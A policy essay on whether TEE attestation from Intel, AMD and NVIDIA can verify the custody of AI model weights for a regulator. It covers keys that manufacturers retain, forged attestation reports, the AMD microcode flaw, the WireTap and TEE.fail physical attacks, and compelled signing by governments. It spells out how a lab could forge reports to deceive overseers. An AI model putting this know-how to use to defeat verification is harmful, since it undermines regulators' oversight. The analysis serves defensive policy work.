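A chipmaker that wanted to mislead a regulator would not need a back door in its chips, which is what China's complaint against NVIDIA is about, because it already holds the keys that make a report count as genuine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers TEEs, notes that nothing in the design of attestation stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from working together to produce a valid report for a fake machine. Whether anyone would notice depends on how they did it.

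The crudest way for a manufacturer, or a thief with its signing key, to forge an attestation is to certify a key that isn't in any chip. But if the certificate names an invented chip, a registry like Google's would expose the forgery, because no operator has that chip in its inventory.

A company that kept a copy of a real chip's secret can calculate that chip's signing key and use it on another computer. The false report then comes with the chip's authentic certificate, and the chip it names really is in the right building. A verifier has no mathematical way to tell the false report from a true one.

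The manufacturer could also sign firmware that reports the approved measurements regardless of what software is running. Someone has to install it, which is an obstacle for a thief but not for a lab that runs its own servers. Without changing the chip, the manufacturer could instead add a bad measurement to the list of good ones. Anyone who downloads the list can see the extra entry, unless the company sends different lists to different customers. The company could also keep a version with a known flaw on the list and later call it an oversight.

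### Which secrets the manufacturers keep

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at Ritual, says that Intel and AMD "almost certainly retain the root key material" for every processor they ship, but calls this speculative. The companies' own documents settle part of the question.

Intel burns two root secrets into each processor that supports SGX. The Root Sealing Key protects data that isolated programs store on disk. The Provisioning Root Key is the source of the certification key behind every attestation. Intel says it removes all traces of the sealing key from its systems once the key is in the chip. But *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) says that Intel "stores a copy" of the provisioning key and uses it to derive each processor's certification key. All four authors worked at Intel,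 which first published the paper in 2021. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, older Intel documentation described these copies as stored in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, in a protected data centre.

Intel handles servers with two processors differently, and servers with several GPUs usually have two. When the server first starts, its processors generate random platform keys, encrypt them for Intel and put them in a file called the platform manifest. The owner can submit this file through direct registration, where Intel stores the platform keys permanently, or through indirect registration, where Intel derives the certification key and then discards the platform keys.

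The server's certificate records the choice in a field called CachedKeys, which is true if Intel stored the keys and false if it didn't. Intel's *SGX Multi-Package Attestation Components* explains that nobody can reverse the setting for that set of keys. A regulator can therefore check the certificate to see whether Intel claims to hold a server's keys, and could require labs to use indirect registration. The regulator would still have to trust Intel's claim, because Intel has the keys briefly in either case and receives new ones whenever a security update raises the firmware version.

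AMD's practice has to be inferred. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a service that creates a chip's certificate when somebody asks for it. The request contains only the chip's identifier and a set of firmware version numbers. The chip's signing key changes with those numbers, so AMD must be able to work out the public half of a key without contacting the chip. Customers can even fetch certificates for firmware that AMD hasn't released yet. (The specification's list of errors has the service rejecting such requests. But chips sold years ago still need certificates for new firmware, so the inference holds either way.)

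AMD could in theory have calculated all the public keys at the factory and kept only those. On its Milan processors, three of the version numbers can each take 128 values and the fourth can take 256, which gives:

128³ × 256 ≈ 537 million keys per chip

The newer Turin processors have a fifth version number, which raises the number of possible keys per processor to about 69 billion. Storing that many keys for every processor is implausible, so AMD very probably holds each chip's secret or something equivalent to it. This isn't certain, because some cryptographic schemes let a company derive new public keys without knowing the private ones. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, treats it as a general fact that the manufacturer knows either the attestation key or the secret behind it.

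AMD is more explicit about the VLEK, which a cloud provider can load in place of the chip's own key. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a 256-bit seed for each combination of provider and product line, and Eisoldt and colleagues report that AMD's key distribution system maintains these seeds. A provider requests a VLEK for a particular chip, but AMD defines the key as unique to the provider and the firmware version. Someone who stole one seed might therefore be able to sign for every machine of that product line in a provider's fleet.

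NVIDIA is the hardest of the three to assess. Gu and colleagues found that it fuses an identity key into each GPU during manufacture, but that doesn't show whether NVIDIA kept a copy of the private key. It needs only the public key to issue a certificate, so it could have discarded its copy of the private key.

| Secret | What happens to it after manufacture | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's provisioning key, single-processor server | Intel keeps a copy | Documented |
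| Intel's platform keys, direct registration | Intel stores them | Documented, and marked in the certificate |
| Intel's platform keys, indirect registration | Intel uses them briefly and discards them | Intel's statement |
| Intel's sealing key | Intel deletes it | Intel's statement |
| AMD's chip secret | AMD can apparently recreate the keys that depend on it | Inferred |
| AMD's seeds for cloud providers | AMD keeps them | Documented |
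| NVIDIA's GPU identity key | NVIDIA may or may not have a copy | Unknown |
| Private keys behind the root certificates | Each company needs its own to issue new intermediate certificates | Follows from the design |

The engineer's claim is therefore better supported than "speculative" suggests. Intel has publicly confirmed it for single-processor servers, and the evidence about AMD is strong. But the claim is too broad if it covers Intel's sealing key, which Intel says it deletes, or servers with indirect registration.

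The manufacturer's retained keys sign reports, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that somebody who can forge a report can't necessarily decrypt a TEE that is already running. The engineer therefore oversimplifies in suggesting that somebody with both these keys and the operator's control of the network would hold the encrypted data and the key to it. For model weights, though, the result could be just as bad, because a forged report can be enough to get the model key from the broker.

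### Why someone must always be able to sign firmware

A chipmaker can't destroy all its signing keys after manufacture, because researchers keep finding faults in processors for years. Part of a processor's behaviour depends on microcode, low-level instructions that the manufacturer can patch. The chip is supposed to accept only patches that the manufacturer has signed. Destroying the keys would prevent anyone from adding a back door through a signed patch, but it would also prevent the manufacturer from repairing the chip.

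Each patch has a security version number, which the manufacturer raises when it fixes a vulnerability. Because the processor's keys depend on this number, a machine with a faulty old patch can't sign as an up-to-date one. On Intel's multi-processor servers, the microcode can use the keys for its own version and earlier ones, but not later ones. Intel says that such updates generally happen no more than twice a year.

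Version numbers do not restrain the manufacturer, because the manufacturer chooses them. AMD defines a chip's signing key as unique to the chip and its firmware versions, without mentioning a hash of the firmware. If AMD signed two different patches with the same version number, the chip would presumably sign with the same key under both, and a checker would see the expected version from a properly certified chip. Intel also ties its keys to version numbers. NVIDIA's GPUs report hashes of their firmware, so a checker would notice different firmware with the same version number unless that firmware reported a false hash or NVIDIA listed it as good.

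Security updates are also a good place to hide a malicious change, because operators are under pressure to install them quickly. Glaze notes that contracts often forbid a company from publishing a fix's source code until an agreed date. Even a company that normally publishes everything may therefore distribute firmware that outsiders can't yet review.

Revocation cancels trust in a compromised chip or key. Intel's registration service rejects any server that contains a revoked processor, and AMD publishes a list of revoked certificates. But AMD's list apparently can't single out one chip, because standard revocation lists identify certificates by issuer and serial number, and AMD's specification gives every chip certificate the serial number zero.

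Manufacturers can also be slow to deal with a compromised machine. Sakurai points out that somebody has to report it and then wait for the manufacturer to act. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that runs the machines issues its own certificate for each chip's permanent identifier and can cancel it immediately. Checking this extra certificate took about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware. The certificate helps after a theft from a single machine, but it does not protect against a manufacturer that forges reports in the name of a chip whose certificate has not been cancelled.

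### The flaw in AMD's signature check

An attacker who can bypass the signature check doesn't need the manufacturer's key. In February 2025, Google's security researchers disclosed that AMD's Zen 1 through Zen 4 processors would accept microcode that AMD had never signed.

Each microcode patch carries a public key, and the chip checks that key against a stored fingerprint of AMD's real one. AMD had used AES-CMAC to calculate the fingerprint, a function with its own secret key. Anyone who learns that secret key can produce other inputs with the same fingerprint. All the affected generations used the same secret key, which the researchers recovered from a processor and recognized as an example from a publication by NIST, the US standards agency. They could then construct a different public key that matched AMD's fingerprint and calculate the corresponding private key. To demonstrate the attack,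 they released a patch that made the processor's random number instruction always return 4.

The attack required administrator rights on the host, which a lab with its own servers can give to anyone. Confidential computing is supposed to protect against people with those rights, but malicious microcode could undermine a confidential virtual machine while AMD's certificates remained valid.

AMD released the first Zen processors in 2017, so the flaw existed for about seven years before Google reported it in September 2024. Someone else may have found it during that time. AMD gave its customers a fix in December 2024, and Google held back the full details until March 2025 to give them time to install it. The repaired firmware has a higher version number, so a checker can confirm from an attestation that a machine has the fix.

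Intel's processors have had serious failures too. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ÆPIC Leak, in which a microcode error let an attacker extract secrets and forge attestations with software alone. Mark Ermolov of the Russian security company Positive Technologies later read the Provisioning Root Key out of an Intel processor and reported that the sealing key was also compromised. According to heise online, Intel replied that the processor was a discontinued low-cost Celeron, that Ermolov had physical access to it, and that the vulnerabilities involved had had patches since 2017. Intel's reply is reasonable for current servers.

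### What happened when manufacturers lost secrets

Intel's store of provisioning keys resembles the secrets that the security company RSA lost in 2011. RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new login code about every minute. Each token calculates its codes from a secret seed, and RSA kept copies of the seeds.

Intruders got into RSA's network through a phishing email. RSA detected the attack and announced it in March 2011, but said only that the intruders had taken information related to SecurID. In May, somebody used that information to attack the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, which detected the attack. In June, RSA confirmed the connection and offered to replace customers' tokens. Ten years passed before former RSA employees said publicly, in the magazine Wired, that the intruders had stolen the seeds. RSA noticed the theft quickly, but its customers waited nearly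 three months for a clear warning.

Gemalto, a maker of SIM cards, detected intrusions in 2010 and 2011 but did not identify who was behind them. In 2015, The Intercept published documents leaked by Edward Snowden in which British and American intelligence agencies described an operation in those years to steal encryption keys for the company's cards. Gemalto then reviewed its records and agreed that the agencies had probably broken into its office networks, but denied that they could have taken keys on a massive scale.

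NVIDIA has lost signing keys as well. In early 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ stole data from the company and leaked two code-signing certificates with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows could still accept drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to sign malware. The keys were not used for attestation. It is mildly reassuring that NVIDIA might notice an intrusion quickly, but Lapsus$ wanted money and publicity, whereas a state that stole an attestation key would try to keep the theft secret, as the agencies did with Gemalto.

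None of these companies set out to deceive its customers, so their cases are better evidence about theft than about dishonesty. They suggest that keeping copies of millions of device secrets is risky even if the manufacturer is honest.

### Root keys and quantum computers

A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate an RSA or ECDSA private key from its public key. AMD's root and intermediate keys use 4,096-bit RSA, and its chips sign reports with ECDSA on a 384-bit elliptic curve. Intel's certificates use ECDSA on a 256-bit curve, and NVIDIA's use it on a 384-bit curve. Anyone who calculated a manufacturer's private root key this way could certify any number of nonexistent chips, and the manufacturer would have no break-in to detect.

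Governments have told organisations to replace these algorithms. The US National Security Agency requires software and firmware in national security systems to use only quantum-resistant signatures by 2030. NIST's 2024 draft plan would disallow all RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035. AMD's root certificates are valid for 25 years, so one issued in 2025 would expire in 2050, fifteen years after NIST's proposed cut-off. A chip certificate that AMD issues this month will be valid until December 2033.

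A verifier's certificate is easy to replace, but chips are harder to change. AMD says that the public half of its root key is "bound to each device". If a chip's permanent start-up code can check only RSA signatures, the owner may have to replace the chip to use another kind. A regulator that expects to rely on attestations in the 2030s should ask which signatures a chip can check and produce before a lab buys tens of thousands of those chips.

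Intel's registration process could also expose a server's keys to a future quantum computer. According to enclaive's *Platform registration*, the server encrypts its platform keys for Intel with 3,072-bit RSA. Someone who copied the platform manifest containing those keys today could decrypt it once a quantum computer could break RSA, and owners who use indirect registration have to keep their manifests. By then, verifiers should be rejecting firmware that old, but a lab could still use the recovered keys to fabricate reports about where its weights had been in 2026. A regulator can guard against this by collecting reports when the hardware produces them and recording the date, rather than asking for them years later.

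### What would settle the question

Retained secrets would largely stop being a concern if each chip generated its own identity key and gave the manufacturer only the public half. The main drawback is that the manufacturer could no longer calculate new keys for later firmware versions, so every machine would have to register again after a security update. Intel's multi-processor servers already register again after these updates and generate their own keys, so in principle the main change would be to send Intel public keys instead of encrypted secret ones.

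Outsiders would still need evidence that the factory followed the procedure. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, invites independent witnesses to the ceremonies where it uses the key that secures the domain name system. A chipmaker could do the same when it creates a root key or uses it to certify an intermediate authority. Witnesses could confirm that the key was inside a hardware security module and that the company recorded each use. They couldn't watch millions of chips being made, so inspectors would have to examine the factory's equipment and test a sample of the chips.

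A public log of chip certificates would reveal any issued for nonexistent chips if somebody compared it with production records and operators' inventories. AMD's service currently provides a certificate to anyone who supplies a chip's identifier, but IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* notes that the interface has no way to list certificates. Outsiders therefore can't use it to count how many AMD has issued.

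A certificate log would not reveal a recreated key, because the forger would use the chip's existing certificate. To expose the forgery, the chip could include a counter in every report and increase it each time. Two different reports with the same number would show that two machines were using one key. Some security keys used to log in to websites have such a counter. The counter would work only if one party could collect all of a chip's reports, and a lab cooperating with the forger might withhold some of them.

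For firmware, reviewers would need the source code of each patch and a way to confirm that the chip was running it. The attestation report would have to include a hash of the microcode as well as its version number, and permanent circuitry would have to calculate that hash, since malicious microcode could supply a false one. Getting the source code may be harder. Glaze thinks a cloud provider would show its complete code only to a government that spent billions and signed a confidentiality agreement. Chipmakers would probably be at least as protective, but governments that buy many of their chips could make access to the source code a condition of purchase.

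A regulator could start much more cheaply by asking Intel, AMD and NVIDIA for a signed statement of which device secrets they keep, where they keep them and who can use them. Intel has already published much of this information.

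## Does physical possession of the machines defeat attestation?

A manufacturer may guard its own copies of its chips' secrets well, but it also ships every secret to a customer, inside a chip that the customer can put on a workbench. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe equipment for getting at those secrets that they built for under $1,000 from second-hand parts a hobbyist could buy. For years the usual reassurance was that this took a specialist laboratory, and the paper cites an earlier estimate that the equipment would cost about $170,000.

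Researchers, mainly at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, disclosed two such attacks in the autumn of 2025, first WireTap and then TEE.fail.

| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Technology | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Processors | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation, and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
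| Time | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |

The times come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

### What the researchers obtained

TEE.fail requires physical access to a server and control of its operating system. Anyone who owns and runs a server has both. A burglar might have only physical access, and at a large cloud provider the technicians who handle the machines may not be the engineers who administer them.

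On Intel machines, the researchers extracted genuine keys from the attestation chain. The WireTap researchers said this "allows any hacker to masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). TEE.fail did the same for TDX. Chuang and colleagues could then sign a report about any software on any computer, and one forgery with nonsensical measurements still verified at Intel's highest trust level. A checker who compared the measurements with the approved values would have rejected that forgery, but a forger can just as easily fill in the approved values.

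The result for AMD was narrower. On Zen 5 processors, the researchers recovered a signing key belonging to a program inside a confidential virtual machine, not the key the chip uses to sign its attestation reports. This shows that someone with physical possession of an AMD server can extract secrets from the protected area, possibly including the key to a model's weights, but not that they can forge AMD's reports.

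Researchers defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation without extracting a key from a GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's protection depends on the same assumptions as the CPU's and relies on the confidential virtual machine to configure the GPU. Once the researchers could forge the CPU's report, they presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They ran two applications without TEE protection, one of them a front end for a large language model, and still passed NVIDIA's check. A regulator facing this attack would receive an acceptable Intel report and a genuine NVIDIA report while the weights sat on an ordinary server.

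The researchers tested Intel and AMD processors, so their results don't show how well NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin racks, which use NVIDIA's own CPU, would resist a hostile owner.

### What Intel and AMD say they promised

Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), published on the day of the disclosure, states that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" on such physical attacks. Intel did not assign the flaw a CVE, the standard identifier for a recognised vulnerability. It also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption hardware, so the affected processors will stay vulnerable.

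AMD responded the same day in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it had given the same reason for not fixing an earlier flaw.

This exclusion predates the attacks. AMD's notice refers to a technical paper from 2020 that lists what SEV-SNP resists. Memory encryption was meant to stop simpler physical attacks, such as removing the memory and reading it elsewhere, and Rezabek and colleagues note that both companies explicitly excluded active tampering with a running machine.

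In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) accepts that the attacks need physical access but says this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." One of his readers, Rob Stubbs, replied that the main benefit of TEEs is protection from malicious software on the same machine, and that resisting every physical threat would require anti-tamper mechanisms like those in hardware security modules.

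Stubbs is right about the technical documents and Schneier about what customers have been led to expect. NVIDIA and OPAQUE both offer to protect a lab's weights on a server held at the customer's own premises. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) concludes that users must trust the place where the machine is kept. A checker who wants to trust only the chipmaker must therefore also trust whoever holds the chip.

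In August 2026, AMD announced fixes for a different flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the chip's security processor, which derives the attestation keys. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) says that the attack is outside the threat model but that AMD decided to provide mitigations anyway. It had already released them between November 2025 and April 2026. On the older Milan processors, the fix apparently leaves the boot loader's version number unchanged and sets a separate indicator, so a verifier that compares only version numbers could mistake an unrepaired machine for a repaired one. AMD still does not promise protection against physical attacks, and these fixes do not address TEE.fail.

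### A thief has to get in, but the lab is already there

Suppose a dishonest operator wants the weights of a lab that rents its servers. The operator already has the encrypted file. It extracts a key from one Intel processor, uses it to sign a report for a server that doesn't exist, and sends the report to the lab's key broker. The broker accepts the report as coming from an approved machine and releases the model key.

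The WireTap researchers did almost exactly this to Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data private by processing it in TEEs. They joined its test network with a forged attestation and received the master secret that protects everyone's data.

To defend against such an operator, a lab can have the broker accept only named processors and look for key releases it can't account for, such as a second release to a server that is already running. The lab can also choose an operator whose staff would struggle to tamper with a machine unobserved. None of these measures is certain to work, but the lab at least has a motive to detect theft.

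If the lab runs its own data centre and wants to deceive a regulator, it can get at the hardware without breaking in. It can take a server off the floor, or buy another one, and keep it in a workshop for as long as it likes. The equipment for the attack costs about a thirtieth of the $30,000 that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100 GPU. Many of the employees involved might not realise anything was wrong, because a lab's security team has legitimate reasons to test whether its hardware resists attack.

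Guards and potential witnesses make such tampering risky at a large cloud, but at the lab's own site the guards work for the lab, and an engineer carrying a server down a corridor isn't suspicious.

A lab doesn't need forged reports to keep a spare copy of the weights on an unattested machine. But if the regulator knows which servers run the model and expects a report from each, forged reports would let engineers log in and read the weights on servers that supposedly shut them out.

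The regulator can make this more laborious. An Intel report identifies the platform whose key signed it, so a thousand reports from one platform would look odd. If the regulator requires a different identity for each of 1,000 servers, the lab has to extract 1,000 keys:

1,000 × 15 minutes = 250 hours

That is more than six working weeks for one person, not counting the time to install and remove the equipment. Security updates that change the keys would force the lab to start again. More people would probably have to know, and one of them might talk, but a determined lab could still do it.

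### Guards and lists of known machines

Engineers who rely on large clouds think that guards and surveillance are adequate protection against physical attacks. Flashbots took this position after the TEE.fail researchers attacked a laboratory copy of BuilderNet, its system for assembling blocks of Ethereum transactions. Flashbots replied that operators may run BuilderNet only in vetted cloud environments, where it considers such attacks infeasible, and that no change was necessary.

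The argument holds up well against outsiders but is weaker against insiders, because fifteen minutes is not long. *Physical integrity*, written by a Ritual engineer, concedes that the security now depends entirely on the data centre keeping people away from the machines. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach object that this trust is usually implicit, and want providers to supply verifiable evidence of a machine's location.

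The researchers recommended admitting fewer machines. The WireTap paper advised networks to require further permission before a party can join as a trusted node. Chuang and colleagues suggested confirming that a processor is in a secure cloud or, more strictly, accepting only individual processors known to be in secure places.

Secret Network changed the most. It had let anyone with a valid attestation join. After WireTap, it stopped accepting new nodes, drew up a list of trusted ones and replaced its master secret in case somebody else had already found the attack. Under the current rule, described in Secret Network's *Semi-Permissioned Model*, machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud can join freely, but any other machine needs its hardware identifier on an approved list. Adding an identifier normally takes a vote by the network.

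The WireTap researchers had also attacked Phala's network. Phala (2025) first responded by announcing on 30 September 2025 that it was abandoning SGX for TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing, and described TDX as "hardened against physical bus-level attacks". TEE.fail broke TDX four weeks later. Phala then acknowledged that attestation alone doesn't prove where a workload runs, and it now relies on the Proof of Cloud alliance for that proof.

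Oasis, another blockchain network, had never relied on attestation alone. A machine can join the committee that manages the network's keys only if the network's governance approves it, and operators of its other confidential services must have staked at least 5 million of its tokens. Oasis says WireTap did not affect it, but it tightened the committee's entry requirements after the researchers warned it privately.

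According to *Physical integrity*, every network that published a response either already had controls beyond attestation or added them. None said it would stay open to anyone with a valid attestation report. These networks have money at stake and a strong ideological preference for open membership, so their responses are good evidence that attestation is no longer enough when the machine's holder is unknown.

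An approved list of servers keeps strangers out, but this solution doesn't transfer easily to weight custody. When a regulator checks a lab that owns its data centre, the lab's own servers are on the list, and the lab can extract a key from a listed processor as easily as from any other.

### Resets, inspections and seals

A factory reset gives an Intel server a new identity. This can limit the damage after someone has extracted a key, because a checker can reject forgeries made under the old identity. Secret Network already works this way: a reset changes a machine's identifier, and the owner has to register it again. AMD has announced no equivalent to Intel's scheme, and its chips derive their attestation keys from a permanent secret, so a reset would presumably leave those keys the same.

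Giving a server a new identity is useful when the server passes from an untrustworthy holder to a trustworthy one. It achieves little if the same lab keeps the server, since the lab can extract the new identity's key too.

An outside inspector could close that gap by opening the server, looking for added equipment, watching a reset, recording the new identity and sealing the case. Any key that the lab had extracted earlier would then be useless, and the lab would have to break the seal to get a new one.

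Such a scheme would be burdensome to run because memory modules fail, and each repair would require another visit and reset. The seal would also have to stay intact for months in a building owned by the operator being checked. An operator with thousands of servers could reasonably object to the cost, and a regulator might settle for sealing a random sample or only the machines that run the most dangerous models. That would deter a lab from forging reports on a large scale, but the weights could still leak from a single unsealed server.

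### What would settle the question

The cleanest solution would be hardware that can resist attacks by whoever holds it. The SGX in Intel's older PC processors came closer to this. It had stronger memory protection, but for at most 512 megabytes, and Intel gave it up to let servers encrypt up to a terabyte. Oasis still runs its key manager on the older design and says WireTap doesn't affect it. A key broker might fit within 512 megabytes, but a model with a trillion one-byte weights needs about 2,000 times as much memory. Chuang and colleagues say that strong encryption at server scale needs further research, and they expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

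Other projects would keep attackers physically away from the chip. Flashbots mentions efforts to build physically secure hardware for AI in the cloud, and spaceTEE, which would verify that a computation is running on a satellite, where no one can reach the hardware. A regulator would have convincing evidence of success if a manufacturer promised that its hardware would resist physical attack, and independent researchers with the machine in their own labs then failed for several years to extract a key.

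Until then, a custody claim needs evidence from someone other than the lab or the operator. An ownership endorsement that a lab signs for its own building doesn't qualify. A regulator with the legal power to enter a data centre could start now. It could choose a few servers on the day of the visit, have them reset in front of its inspectors, who would record the servers' identities, and check later reports against those identities.

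## Could a government compel the manufacturer or the operator?

A state that gives its regulator the right to enter a data centre may also have the power to order companies to mislead that regulator. A state might demand four different things, though engineers who worry about this often treat all government orders alike. It might demand business records, such as who rents which server, or the data that an operator stores. It might also order a company to sign altered firmware, the most worrying kind of compelled signing, or to keep quiet.

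Governments routinely demand that companies hand over records and data or keep quiet. A compelled signature would damage a custody claim far more than these demands do, because a checker could not distinguish it from a voluntary one. The best-documented attempt to compel a signature, made against Apple in 2016, ended before any appeal court had ruled on it.

### Records and stored data

The FBI can issue a national security letter, which is a demand for records, without asking a judge. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, lists the four kinds of records the FBI seeks with these letters: telephone and electronic communication records, identifying details held by credit agencies, full credit reports, and financial records. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at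 Ritual, makes a common mistake in saying that such a letter could compel a chipmaker to disclose the signing keys of individual processors, which are not among these records.

The statute that authorizes national security letters to communications companies, *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*, covers subscriber information, billing records and transactional records. It does not cover a processor's signing key or model weights. The letters are routine, and the FBI issued between 8,865 and 11,158 a year from 2023 to 2025. A letter might help the government find out who rents a server, but it can't compel anyone to open the server or sign anything.

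American investigators normally need a warrant to get stored data. The CLOUD Act of 2018, which Congress passed after Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland, makes clear that a provider under US jurisdiction must produce data it controls, wherever the data is stored. The Act could plausibly cover weights in an American company's European data centre. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French approval. He added that this had never happened.

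Encryption is a good defence against a government order to hand over the weights. The CLOUD Act does not require a provider to be able to decrypt what it stores, so a cloud company that holds the encrypted weights but not the key can hand over only the encrypted copy.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act goes further by letting the government demand a provider's help as well as its files. It authorises surveillance of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target, and ODNI estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. In 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that must help, and Goitein (2026), a critic of the law, called the new range "dizzying" in testimony to Congress. An American lab is not a lawful target, but a foreign lab that keeps its model on an American cloud might be if an agency wanted intelligence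 about it.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain in force until they expire, that a court can still hold a company in contempt for disobeying one, and that companies that obey remain protected from lawsuits. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that the orders expire on 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need an individual court order for each target and probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

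The intelligence agencies want Congress to restore the law first. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that on 18 November it was still unclear whether Congress would attach an extension to the annual defence bill. Opponents want agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. This requirement would not help a foreign lab, because agencies could still search for foreigners' data without a warrant.

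### Apple and the FBI, 2016

In December 2015, a married couple shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work phone, an iPhone 5C. His employer, the county, owned the phone and agreed to a search, but nobody knew the passcode. The phone imposed delays after wrong guesses and might erase its data after ten.

An iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed, so the FBI could not remove these limits itself. On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help. The order proposed that Apple write a version of the software that would let the FBI enter guesses electronically, without delays or the risk of erasure. Apple would sign this version and tie it to the phone's unique identifier so it would not run on any other phone. Apple could do all this on its own premises.

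The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their other work. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make the New York Telephone Company help investigators record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how burdensome the help would be, and whether the investigators could manage without it.

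Apple asked Pym to cancel the order. It estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to build the software, and warned that other investigators would soon demand the same. It also argued that Congress had never given the government this power, and that forcing engineers to write and sign code they objected to was compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts.

In its reply, the government said in a footnote that it had not demanded Apple's source code and private signing key because it thought Apple would like that even less. It added that handing them over might be less work for Apple, if Apple preferred to do so. In support, it cited the case of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service that a court had ordered in 2013 to surrender the private keys protecting all its customers' connections. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, first supplied the keys as a printout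 in tiny type. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy, which he did before shutting the service down. An appeal court upheld the penalty in 2014, but mainly because Lavabit had not raised its objections in time.

Pym never ruled on Apple's arguments. The day before the hearing in March, the government said that an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. A week later it reported that it had the data, and Pym cancelled the order. Another magistrate judge, James Orenstein, had meanwhile refused to make Apple extract data from an older iPhone in a New York drugs case. He held that the All Writs Act did not give courts a power that Congress had considered and declined to grant. Neither judge's decision binds other courts, so it remains unsettled whether an American court can compel a company to sign altered software.

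A server processor that accepts only its manufacturer's microcode is in much the same position as the iPhone. The 1977 test might favour the government more in a chip case, because the chipmaker would have a weaker complaint about the labour involved. Apple's estimate comes to between 12 and 40 person-weeks of work, but a chipmaker could sign a false certificate in minutes. Its better argument would be that the order would damage every other customer's trust. A judge would also have to see the order as supporting a lawful search, which fits a criminal investigation of a lab much better than a plan to deceive a foreign regulator.

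### Britain's notices to Apple, 2025 to 2026

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a British minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with investigations. This can include the ability to remove encryption that the operator itself applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the operator may not reveal it without permission.

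In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had given Apple such a notice. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys for most of a user's iCloud data on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read the data. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* says the notice reportedly applied to users worldwide. Later that month Apple announced it was withdrawing the feature in Britain. It could not say whether a notice was the reason, but it said it had never built a back door and never would.

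Apple challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals brought a separate case. The tribunal held a secret hearing in March 2025. In April it rejected the government's argument that even the names of the parties had to stay secret.

Under pressure from the United States, Britain then reportedly withdrew the notice and issued a second one covering only "British users", which the Financial Times revealed in October 2025. The tribunal dismissed Apple's challenge that month because circumstances had changed. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reported that the campaigners' case would continue on "assumed facts", which let the judges consider the law without anyone confirming that a notice existed. In August 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed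 iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Apple had returned to the tribunal to challenge the narrower demand.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) on 19 November 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the judges stated outright that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". They found that confirming this would tell Britain's adversaries nothing they could not find elsewhere. A government spokesperson replied that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies.

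The contents of the notice are still secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) says the parties are aiming for a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027. On 21 November, new users in Britain still could not turn the feature on. Existing users will have to turn it off, but Apple has not set a deadline.

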